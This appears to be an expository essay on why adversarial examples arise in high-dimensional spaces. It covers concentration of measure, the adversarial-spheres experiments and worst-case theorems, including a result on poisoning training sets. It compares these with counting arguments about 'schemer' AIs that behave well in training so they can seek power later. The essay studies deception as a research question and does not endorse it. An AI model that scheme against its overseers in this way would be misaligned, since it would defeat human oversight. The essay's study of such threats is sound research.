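# High-dimensional geometry, adversarial examples and counting arguments about AI goals

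## Adversarial examples, counting arguments and what it means to be generic

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. A network may label a photograph correctly but label a copy that looks identical to people as an ostrich. Researchers have known about such cases since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. In 2018 several groups proposed an explanation that does not depend on the network's design or training. It relies on the fact that, in some spaces with very many dimensions, a tiny set can lie close to almost every point. For certain kinds of data, these groups used this fact to prove theorems about every possible classifier.

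Similar-looking reasoning appears in a separate dispute about what goals advanced AI systems will acquire in training. There, people argue from the size of a set of possible goals to the probability that training will produce one of them. The comparison is useful only if "size" means the same thing in both arguments, and checking that requires a few definitions.

### Images as points

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The input is a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, another standard test collection, has 3,072, because each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so 3,072 numbers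 fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), the possible images of one format fill a cube with sides of length 1, called the input space. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one per label, and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as such a partition. Every point in the cube gets a label, including points that correspond to images no camera would produce.

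Nearly all the points in the cube are images of coloured static, which is what choosing the 3,072 numbers at random produces. How often a classifier's inputs fall in a given region of the cube depends on the data distribution, the probability distribution from which those inputs come. Each region therefore has two sizes, its share of the cube's volume and the probability that an input falls inside it, and for photographs these can differ enormously.

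Researchers also have two common ways to measure how far a changed image is from the original. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The other measure is the largest change to any single number. Turning one value from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 3,071 alone is a change of size 1 on both measures, and it shows up as a speck. Shifting every value by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is much harder to spot, and it is a change of only 0.03 on the largest-change measure but about 1.74 on the Euclidean one. By comparison, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. Neither measure matches human perception very well, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and to prove things about.

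### The error set

The error set of a classifier is the set of all inputs that it labels wrongly. Its measure is the probability that an input from the data distribution falls inside it, which is the classifier's error rate. An adversarial example is a point in the error set that lies very close to an input the classifier labels correctly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study the measure of the error set and the average distance from an input to the nearest point in the set, and the puzzle is that both can be small at once.

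*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions of an adversarial example that are in use. The first requires only that the changed image get a different label from the original. The second requires that label to be wrong for the changed image, and the third requires it to be wrong for the original. For an accurate classifier and a small change, the definitions nearly coincide, because a small change almost never alters what a picture shows. They differ for a perfect classifier, which has an empty error set and so no adversarial examples under the second definition. Its label still has to switch somewhere between one class and the next, so it can have adversarial examples under the first.

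Two groups reported the phenomenon independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied it as a computer security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). They modelled an attacker who can change an input by up to a fixed total distance and who follows the slope of the classifier's score downhill until the label flips. They altered a handwritten "3" so that a classifier labelled it "7". They also attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords, and found that adding as few as five to ten keywords got a file past a linear detector almost every time. The distance limit represented the attacker's effort, and the changes did not have to be invisible.

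Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately, sometimes on entirely different examples, which suggests that the effect was not a quirk of one training run.

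### Having an error nearby and being surrounded by errors

The geometric theorems prove that, for the data they cover, almost every input has an error near it. People confuse this with the similar-sounding claim that almost every point near an input is an error, which the theorems do not prove and which is false for accurate classifiers.

In their original paper, Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST digits, each of which misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Each network misclassified every image altered by changes optimised against it, which had an average size of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate only slightly, to between 2.2% and 2.6%.

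A classifier can label most randomly altered copies of an image correctly and still have an error close to the original. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works this out exactly for a linear classifier, where the boundary between two labels is flat. Suppose we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 3,072 numbers, and the noise carries the image over the boundary 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bell-curve quantity goes beyond 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction 1% of the time, so the boundary must be about 0.23 from the original image.

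The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, because all 3,072 components add to its length, but hardly any of that length points at the wall. The classifier therefore gives the same answer after 99% of random changes of about that length, but a well-aimed change of length 0.23, more than twenty times shorter, is enough to make it fail. In three dimensions, with the wall still 0.23 away, typical noise has a length of only 0.17 and mostly falls short of the wall.

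The same flat wall shows how rare errors can be in the region around an image. A ball centred on the image with a radius of 0.46, twice the distance to the wall, contains errors, but they fill less than one part in $10^{190}$ of its volume. Someone sampling points from the ball at random would in practice never find one, while an attacker who knows which way the wall lies can move straight towards it.

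Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, gives the general rule for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights: the random noise they tolerate grows as the distance to the boundary times the square root of the number of dimensions. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but they often behave as if they did at this scale. In one CIFAR-10 case, Ford and colleagues added noise with a typical length of 2.22 to an image, and the network labelled only 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". A deliberate search found a "frog" error at a distance of 0.159. (A flat wall would have put it at 0.081, so this network did somewhat better than the linear picture predicts.)

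Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A point chosen at random on the number line has probability zero of being a fraction, yet there are fractions as close as you like to every point. The analogy illustrates very well how a set can be both rare and close to everything, but it probably misleads about shape. It suggests that errors are isolated points, whereas in the slices of image space that Ford and colleagues used to illustrate their account, the error found by random noise and the error found by an attack sat in one connected region behind a nearly flat boundary.

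Researchers now have separate names for the two properties. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, uses "adversarial robustness" for the absence of any error within a set distance, and "probabilistic robustness" for the share of random changes that leave the label correct. It found that training a network on adversarial examples improves both in most cases. Training aimed at random changes keeps accuracy on unaltered images higher but gives up adversarial robustness. This is roughly what one would expect from the wall, since a classifier can be right on nearly all of a neighbourhood while its nearest error is still close.

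### Counting tickets and counting goals

In a counting argument, one infers that an outcome will probably have property X because most of the possibilities have it. For example, if a lottery drum holds 1,000 tickets and 990 are blanks, the next ticket drawn has a 99% chance of being blank. This calculation assumes that every ticket has the same chance of being drawn, which people know about lotteries because the organisers build and spin the drum to make it true. Belrose and Pope (2024) make the same observation about coins and dice in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If someone could look at the tickets and choose one, you could infer very little about their choice from the number of blanks.

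*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) relays an example of a counting argument that fails because it leaves out how the outcome is selected. Almost every possible arrangement of a car's parts is not a car, but factories can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

Often the possibilities can't simply be counted. A circle, for example, has infinitely many chords (straight lines joining two points on its edge). The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses them to retell Bertrand's paradox, a standard puzzle in probability. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the edge, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle, it is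 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each procedure makes a uniform choice, but over a different set of possibilities, so the probability is undefined until someone specifies the procedure.

In an infinite space, a measure replaces the count. A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. A property is generic when almost all cases have it under a stated measure, and the word has no meaning without one. In the image cube, for example, a generic point is an image of static if the measure is volume, but a photograph if the measure is the data distribution of a photo collection.

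The disputed counting argument is about schemers, which Carlsmith defines as AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. Very many long-range goals, from making paperclips to universal happiness, would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith notes that "more" strictly requires a measure over goals, and he does not put most weight on this strict version of the argument. Belrose and Pope reject the inference altogether.

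Someone might compare counting arguments about AI goals to the geometric argument about adversarial examples because both start from volume in a space too large to picture and reach worrying conclusions about trained systems. The method worked in the geometric case. It showed that when data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier with even a small fixed error rate has errors close to most inputs. Perhaps reasoning about volume can also tell us something about goals.

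A proof about spheres does not yet explain real image classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy far smaller parts of the cube than such theorems usually assume. Attacks still got easier as the researchers raised the resolution, and they leave the cause open.

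The other reason is that the schemer argument needs schemers to make up most of what training might plausibly reach. A theorem that placed a schemer close to every well-behaved system would not show that, just as the "frog" error at 0.159 does not show that the network usually classifies images as frogs. Nearby errors matter for adversarial examples because an attacker searches for them. A theorem about nearby schemers would matter only if something in training searched for them in a similar way, and whether anything does depends on how training works, not on volume. What must we know about a space before the volume of a set in it is evidence about what will happen?

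## Why a small set of errors lies close to almost every point

When inputs are drawn evenly over the surface of a sphere, the share of the surface that a set covers equals the probability that an input lands in it. An error set covering 1% of the surface therefore means an error rate of 1%. This makes the sphere a good place to see how a set can be small and still lie close to almost every point, and the derivation works for any kind of classifier.

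The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. With n = 3 it is the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1.

### Nearly all the area is near the equator

We can call any direction "up". A point's height is its coordinate in that direction, from −1 at the south pole to 1 at the north pole. The equator is the set of points at height 0. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. A typical height is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.045 in 500 and 0.01 in 10,000.

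In high dimensions, most of the sphere's area lies near the equator because slices shrink quickly with height. The slice at height x is a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ with one dimension fewer, and its size is proportional to that radius raised to the power n − 2. At a height of 0.1 the radius is 0.995, so on a globe the circle of latitude is half a percent shorter than the equator. In 500 dimensions the radius is raised to the power 498, and the slice has only 8% of the equator's size. At a height of 0.2 it has about 1/26,000 of the equator's size.

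In the lecture course *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, Boaz Klartag (2025) shows that the density of a random point's height $x$ is proportional to $(1-x^2)^{(n-3)/2}$. (The exponent contains n − 3 rather than n − 2 because the surface slopes, which adds a little area to bands away from the equator.) For n = 3 the exponent is zero and every height is equally likely, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. As n grows, the density approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. On a globe, 10% of the area lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator. On the sphere in 500 dimensions about 97.5% does, and in 10,000 dimensions less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the area lies outside that band.

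"Up" was an arbitrary choice, so the same holds for every equator. A point can be near the equators for 500 perpendicular directions at once, because the squares of 500 heights of about 0.045 add up to 1. Two random points are also almost always nearly perpendicular. If you turn the sphere so that the first point is the north pole, the second will almost always be near the equator, at a straight-line distance of about √2, or 1.41.

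### The best arrangement of the errors

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and we can choose where that 1% lies. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, the best arrangement is a single round cap around a pole. Scattering the errors would be worse because each patch would have its own neighbours.

This plan is the best one by the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, a theorem found by the French mathematician Paul Lévy. An isoperimetric inequality gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when expanded, where expanding a set by t means adding every point within a distance t of it. In the plane, a circle has the shortest boundary for its area, so a thin border around it adds less area than an equally thin border around any other shape of the same area. On the sphere, the cap takes the place of the circle. As Klartag states the theorem, if a set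 covers at least as much of the sphere as some cap does, it still covers at least as much after both are expanded by the same distance.

When a set is expanded by t, the share of the sphere still uncovered is the probability that a random point is more than t from the set. The integral of this share over all t is the mean distance from a random point to the set. Of all sets of the same size, a cap leaves the largest share uncovered at every t, so it has the largest mean distance.

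What remains is to find out how far away a cap is. Put the cap at the north pole, so that it consists of all points above some height. The height of a random point follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a cap of measure μ begins at a height of about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve quantity exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 0.01 it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions the edge of the cap is therefore only about 0.10 above the equator, and in 10,000 dimensions only 0.023. On a globe a cap with the same 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98 and looks like a small polar ice sheet.

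A point on the equator has to move roughly the height of the cap's edge to reach the cap. Points in the northern half are closer and points in the southern half are farther away, but the differences almost cancel, so the mean distance in 500 dimensions is also about 0.10, compared with about 1.2 on the globe. The cap covers the same share of the area in both cases, but in 500 dimensions nearly all the points outside it lie close to its edge.

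This is the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues: for data spread evenly over the sphere, the mean distance from an input to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, for every classifier with error rate μ. Strictly, they prove it only up to a constant factor and use the bell curve as an approximation. They then checked the formula by sampling a million points and measuring their distances to actual caps, and it matched closely with no extra factor. (The proof sketch in their appendix has an additional √2 and prints $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ where it needs $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, which may puzzle anyone who looks it up.)

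| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.048 |

The table gives the formula's upper limit on the mean distance to the nearest error. Improving accuracy raises this limit only slowly. In 500 dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about 6,000 to double the limit.

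The 2.33 also appeared in the calculation by Ford and colleagues, where noise carried an image over a flat boundary 1% of the time. The numbers match because a flat cut through the sphere leaves a cap on one side. Ford and colleagues had to assume that the boundary was flat, but by the isoperimetric inequality, a flat boundary is the classifier's best case, and any other shape brings the errors closer on average.

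### From 1% to nearly everything

No large group of points on the sphere lies far from every error, though a small mean distance alone wouldn't rule one out. Expanding the 1% cap by 0.10 in 500 dimensions takes its edge to the equator, where it covers half the sphere. Expanding it by another 0.10 takes the edge equally far into the southern half and covers 99%. A set that isn't negligible to begin with covers almost everything after a slight expansion, a behaviour mathematicians call concentration of measure.

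There is a version without any bell-curve approximation. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove that if a set covers at least half of the sphere, in three or more dimensions, then its expansion by t misses at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the area. With n = 500 and t = 0.2 that is about two parts in 100,000, whatever the shape of the original half. (They measure distance along the surface. Straight-line distances are slightly shorter, so the conclusion holds for those too.)

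An error set normally covers much less than half of the sphere, but applying the inequality twice handles this case. Let E be a set with 1% of the area, and suppose that expanding it by a distance s still does not cover half of the sphere. Then the uncovered points make up at least half. Every point of E is at least s away from all of them, so expanding the uncovered set by s would miss E. The measure of E is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-ns^2/2}$. For a set with 1% of the area in 500 dimensions, this means s can be at most 0.125. So expanding E by just over 0.125 covers half the sphere, and expanding it by a further 0.125 covers all but 1%. The exact calculation with caps gave 0.10 for each step, so the general inequality is only slightly weaker.

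Wrongly labelled points also lie close to correctly labelled ones, because the correctly labelled set, which has 99% of the area, expands in the same way. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a wrongly labelled point to the nearest correct one is at most about 0.015, and the cap is again the extreme case. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the sphere are ordinary errors. Almost any error is a small step from some input that the classifier gets right, so the errors an attacker constructs have no feature that would let a detector distinguish them from other errors.

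The limit on the distance depends on how quickly the error rate μ falls as the number of dimensions n rises. As μ shrinks, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ grows roughly as the square root of $2\ln(1/\mu)$. If μ stays at 1% while n rises, the limit shrinks towards zero. If μ falls exponentially with n, the growth in the numerator cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ and the limit stays roughly constant. The theorem is therefore compatible with a classifier that is robust in a million dimensions and makes some errors, provided that they are extraordinarily rare.

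### Two concentric spheres

None of this guarantees that a trained network will have errors, or that its errors will be anywhere near as well placed as a cap. Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain built a task to check. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must determine which sphere it is on. The two spheres are equally likely. The researchers chose 1.3 arbitrarily. They wanted a data distribution that they knew exactly, could sample from without limit and could make harder by raising n.

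They began with 500 dimensions and a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, a standard design in which each unit passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero. They trained the network for a million steps with 50 new points at each, or 50 million points in all. They then tested it on 10 million fresh points from each sphere, and it labelled all 20 million correctly.

Like the attack of Biggio and colleagues, their attack followed a slope in small steps, but it moved uphill on the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on its own sphere, so its correct label never changed. They stopped at the first error. The attack found errors without leaving the set where the data lies, which ruled out a popular explanation of the time, that adversarial examples exist only because attacks push inputs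 off that set.

On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on this sphere were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far. Finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general, so the attack may have missed closer ones, which would make the true mean lower than 0.18.

The mean distance of 0.18 is the largest the bound allows in 500 dimensions for an error rate of about 3 in 100,000. A network with that rate would have made about 300 errors on the 10 million inner points. This one made none, so its real error rate must have been much lower, and the bound would have allowed a larger distance. At an error rate of one in 10 million, for instance, the limit would be 0.23. Geometry therefore caps the distance the network could have achieved, but it does not fully explain why the distance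 was as small as 0.18.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked at two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space, in which the two spheres appear as concentric circles. In a slice along randomly chosen directions, the network's boundary was almost a perfect circle between them. In a slice through one of the worst errors, the boundary was badly warped, and in a slice through two of them, the network misclassified the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Even a full circle of errors is a vanishingly small part of a sphere in 500-dimensional space.

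Gilmer and colleagues repeated the same training with the number of dimensions set to each multiple of ten from 10 to 100. In every case below 100, the network eventually reached a point where the attack found no errors from 100 random starts. (In two dimensions, 100 training examples were enough for a network with no errors on either circle.) At n = 100 the attack still succeeded, but the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7. A failed attack does not prove that there were no errors, but the pattern fits the formula, which allows rare errors to be farther away in lower dimensions.

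### Sixty networks against the bound

A single network whose error rate is too low to measure is a weak test of a formula about error rates, so Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more in 500 dimensions. They used three designs: the small ReLU network, a much larger one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and a "quadratic" network whose units square their inputs. They trained each design on sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points and on an unlimited supply, with four random starts for each combination. At several moments during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the distance to the nearest error from 100 attacks.

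For every network, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that its error rate allowed. A few networks came out slightly above the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attributed to noise in the estimates and to attacks that missed the nearest error. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so networks with the same accuracy could have had errors scattered throughout the sphere, with a mean distance close to zero. A design with 29 million parameters did no worse on this measure than a far simpler one.

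So for these networks the error rate alone nearly determined the distance, and the only way to move errors much farther away was to make fewer of them. However, networks with 10,000 or more training points soon became too accurate for a million samples to reveal their error rate. Those snapshots are missing, so the comparison covers only the less accurate networks. The match may also be peculiar to spheres, since in the group's own test on MNIST digits an ordinary network fell far short of the best that geometry would allow.

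### A network that can be right for the wrong reasons

The quadratic network shows how a classifier can be wrong in a great many places even when its error rate is far too low to measure. The network has one hidden layer, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. It then adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a constant and adds another constant. This design suits the task well because the squared length of a point is also a sum of squares.

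With 1,000 hidden units and 500 inputs there are 500,002 adjustable numbers, but a rotation of the coordinates reduces the classifier to 500 coefficients. The network puts a point with rotated coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_{500}$ on the outer sphere if

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 > 1,$$

and otherwise on the inner one. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, about the common centre of the data. A coefficient $\alpha_i$ fixes how far the boundary is from the centre along axis i, namely $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$.

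The network makes no errors exactly when the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, which means all 500 coefficients must lie between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. A coefficient above 1 puts the boundary inside the inner sphere along that axis, which causes errors on the inner sphere, and a coefficient below 0.59 puts it outside the outer sphere, which causes errors there.

With unlimited training data, all the coefficients were right, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to a million points, the trained network again made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper is inconsistent about how many. The main text gives 325 wrong out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, while a figure caption and a later passage give 394 and $10^{-11}$.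 Perhaps the numbers come from two different runs. In both versions, well over half the coefficients were wrong and the error rate was tiny.

A typical point has about the same squared coordinate, 1/500, on every axis, so the sum is roughly the average of the 500 coefficients. That average only needs to be near 0.8, halfway between the limits, and it hardly matters which coefficients are too high and which are too low.

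In an extreme hypothetical case, 250 coefficients are 0.3 and the other 250 are 1.3. All 500 are outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.8. On the inner sphere, the network errs only when more than 70% of a point's squared length lies along the axes with coefficient 1.3. For a random point in 500 dimensions, that share is almost always so close to 50% that the network misclassifies fewer than one point in 100 million on either sphere. In 20 dimensions, with ten coefficients of each kind, the share varies much more, and the network would misclassify about one inner point in ten.

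An attacker can deliberately raise the second group's share by moving length into it from the first group. For a typical inner point, raising the share from 50% to 70% takes a move of only about 0.21. The attacker makes a small change on each of the 500 axes, and all the changes push the sum in the same direction.

By contrast, one wrong coefficient does almost no harm. If a single $\alpha_i$ is 1.2 and the rest are 0.8, errors occur on the inner sphere only where the corresponding coordinate is above 0.71 or below −0.71. These regions make up less than one part in $10^{70}$ of the surface, and a typical point is about 0.77 away from them. The classifier is therefore robust for most purposes despite its errors, which the formula allows when errors are this rare.

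So the number of ways to be almost perfectly accurate increases enormously with the number of dimensions, and few of them are flawless. This matters for the counting arguments discussed later. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that compares a sum of squared coordinates with a threshold could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of only $10^{-14}$. They also trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions. A flawless solution needs twice as many units, because a network with 1,000 must have at least 1,000 coefficients equal to zero. The trained network still had estimated error rates of only $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer.

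### Training away from a perfect start

Errors can appear even when training begins from a good starting point. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with all 500 coefficients in the right range. The network already gave points on the inner sphere only a 0.16% probability of being on the outer one, and gave points on the outer sphere a probability of 99.94%. Within 1,000 steps of further training, the attack could find errors again.

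The loss on random test points fell throughout training. Like most classifiers, this network learned by minimising a loss that penalises doubt as well as mistakes, so even a network that classifies every point correctly can lower its loss by becoming more certain. The loss does not constrain each coefficient individually. Raising one from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the sum for a typical point by less than 0.001, but it puts the points near one axis on the wrong side of the boundary. Over the same period, the loss at the worst points rose steeply, and the number of wrong coefficients rose at a similar rate.

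I don't think this means that training always destroys perfect solutions, because the same design reached one on its own with unlimited data.

 The drift shows only that an objective averaged over random points gives very little reason to stay flawless.

### Where the errors come from

The theorem assumes that a classifier makes some errors, so its formula gives no limit for a classifier with an error rate of zero. Such a classifier is easy to write down for the two spheres. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes one that measures the length of the point and compares it with 1.15. It never errs, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it err, which is the best possible result for spheres 0.3 apart. The task can therefore be solved robustly, although geometry makes robustness impossible for classifiers that keep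 a fixed error rate above zero. Why trained networks make errors in the first place is a separate question about data, design and training.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explain one kind of error on this task. Earlier researchers had moved each of a network's training points straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere. The network misclassified every moved copy, though it did well on fresh random points. Bachmann and colleagues study ReLU networks whose only bias (a constant that does not depend on the input) is at the output. If that constant is zero, making a point 11% longer makes the output 11% larger and cannot change its sign, so a point and its copy always get the same label. Such a network relies on a point's direction, which carries no information here, instead of its length.

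In infinitely wide networks, accuracy on the copies provably jumps in sharp steps as the output bias or the number of training points rises, and it can go from zero to perfect. An ordinary network of width 1,000 showed the same jumps as the bias rose. These changes fix a narrower failure than adversarial examples in general, since the copies are particular points and not the worst ones within some distance. But the jumps show that errors on the spheres can appear or disappear with a design choice while the geometry stays the same.

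Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, solve the task much more fully by using the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. If you link every pair closer than about 1.49, all the inner points form one cluster and every outer point stands alone. A new point either joins the cluster or doesn't, and moving it by up to 0.0375 almost never changes which. Garg and colleagues turn the links into numerical features on which a simple classifier can be trained, and prove that these features are constant on each sphere apart from a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is the kind of error rate that the isoperimetric inequality allows a robust classifier to have. (The more obvious method of copying the label of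 the nearest training point fails, because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer ones.)

Głuch and Urbanke instead start from any accurate classifier and try to make it robust. They cut the space at random into small cells and give each cell the label that the original classifier most often assigns to data in it, which removes isolated errors. A point then has an error nearby only if its own cell has the wrong label or if it is close to a cell wall. In high dimensions it is hard to stay away from cell walls, so the size of change that the new classifier is guaranteed to withstand falls in proportion to $1/n$, considerably faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the limit for a fixed error rate.

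## Theorems that cover every classifier, and their conditions

On the sphere, a 1% error rate implied errors near almost every point because a set covering half of the space covers nearly all of it after a slight expansion. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the same argument works in any space with this property. Its theorem uses the concentration function, which measures how strongly a space has the property.

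Take a data distribution μ and a way of measuring distance. For a given distance b, consider every set that has probability at least one half, expand each of them by b, and find the one that still misses the most. The concentration function α(b) is the probability that it misses:

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge 1/2\},$$

where $E_b$ is the set E expanded by b. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, α(b) is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-nb^2/2}$, by the inequality of Aubrun and colleagues.

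Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$. Then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. If $\alpha(b_2)$ is also at most γ, then all but at most a share γ of the inputs lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error. The share of inputs within a given distance of an error is called the adversarial risk at that distance. The proof is the two-step argument from the sphere, with α in place of the sphere's inequality.

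### Which spaces qualify

A "normal Lévy family" is a sequence of spaces, each scaled to be about 1 across, in which $\alpha_n(b)$ is at most $k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$, with the same two constants for every n. Besides the sphere, Mahloujifar and colleagues list Gaussian noise, the solid ball, the cube, the rotations of n-dimensional space and the set of all orderings of n items. They also list every product distribution, meaning one that draws each coordinate independently, if distance is the number of coordinates that differ. In all of these, a classifier with a fixed error rate has errors within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of most inputs. They remark that natural spaces, meaning the ones geometers study, seem more likely than not to be Lévy families. They left open whether photographs behave the same way.

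Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculated the exact constants for strings of n random bits. Errors are hardest for an attacker to reach when they form a Hamming ball, such as "all strings with fewer than k ones", which corresponds to the cap on the sphere. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. The edge of a ball containing 1% of the strings is therefore 2.33 standard deviations below the average, or about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips from a typical string. With 10,000 bits, an attacker who may flip 117 of them can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, and 234 flips raise it to 99%.

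Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the theorem to training sets. A training set of independently drawn examples is a single point in a product space. Suppose a deterministic training method, given 60,000 such examples, produces an unacceptable classifier one time in a hundred. An attacker who sees the full set can raise that to 99 times in a hundred by replacing at most 743 examples, and the replacements can all be correctly labelled. The same holds for any other property of the classifier that ordinary training produces with non-negligible probability.

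*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) uses a different condition, which applies to each class's distribution separately. The condition, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, limits how far probability must move to turn that distribution into another, like sand moved to reshape a heap. The root-mean-square distance is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ is a constant that acts like the class's noise level.

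For adversarial examples, the new heap is the old one restricted to the points that the classifier gets wrong. If those points have probability μ, then D is $\ln(1/\mu)$. All the sand must move into the error set, so the average distance from a point of the class to an error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$, or about 3σ for an error rate of 1%. Dohmatob proves that, at this error rate, no more than 1% of the class is farther than about 6σ from an error. Gaussian distributions, spheres and smooth images of either satisfy the condition, so the theorem recovers most of the results in this section, with slightly worse constants.

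### Images from a smooth generator

All the spaces so far are mathematical idealisations. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tried to model photographs more closely by assuming that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Neural networks of this type can produce quite realistic images. The key assumption is that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving its input by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

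Any image classifier also classifies the generator's inputs, because each input produces one image and each image gets one label. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies. Among boundaries that split the inputs in the same proportions, a flat one has the fewest inputs near it. If no label covers more than half of the distribution, at least 83% of inputs lie within a distance of 2 of an input with another label. The generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, so the corresponding images are at most 2L apart. If we scale the images so that their typical length matches that of the generator's inputs, about $\sqrt{d}$, this change is relatively small whenever L is far below $\sqrt{d}$.

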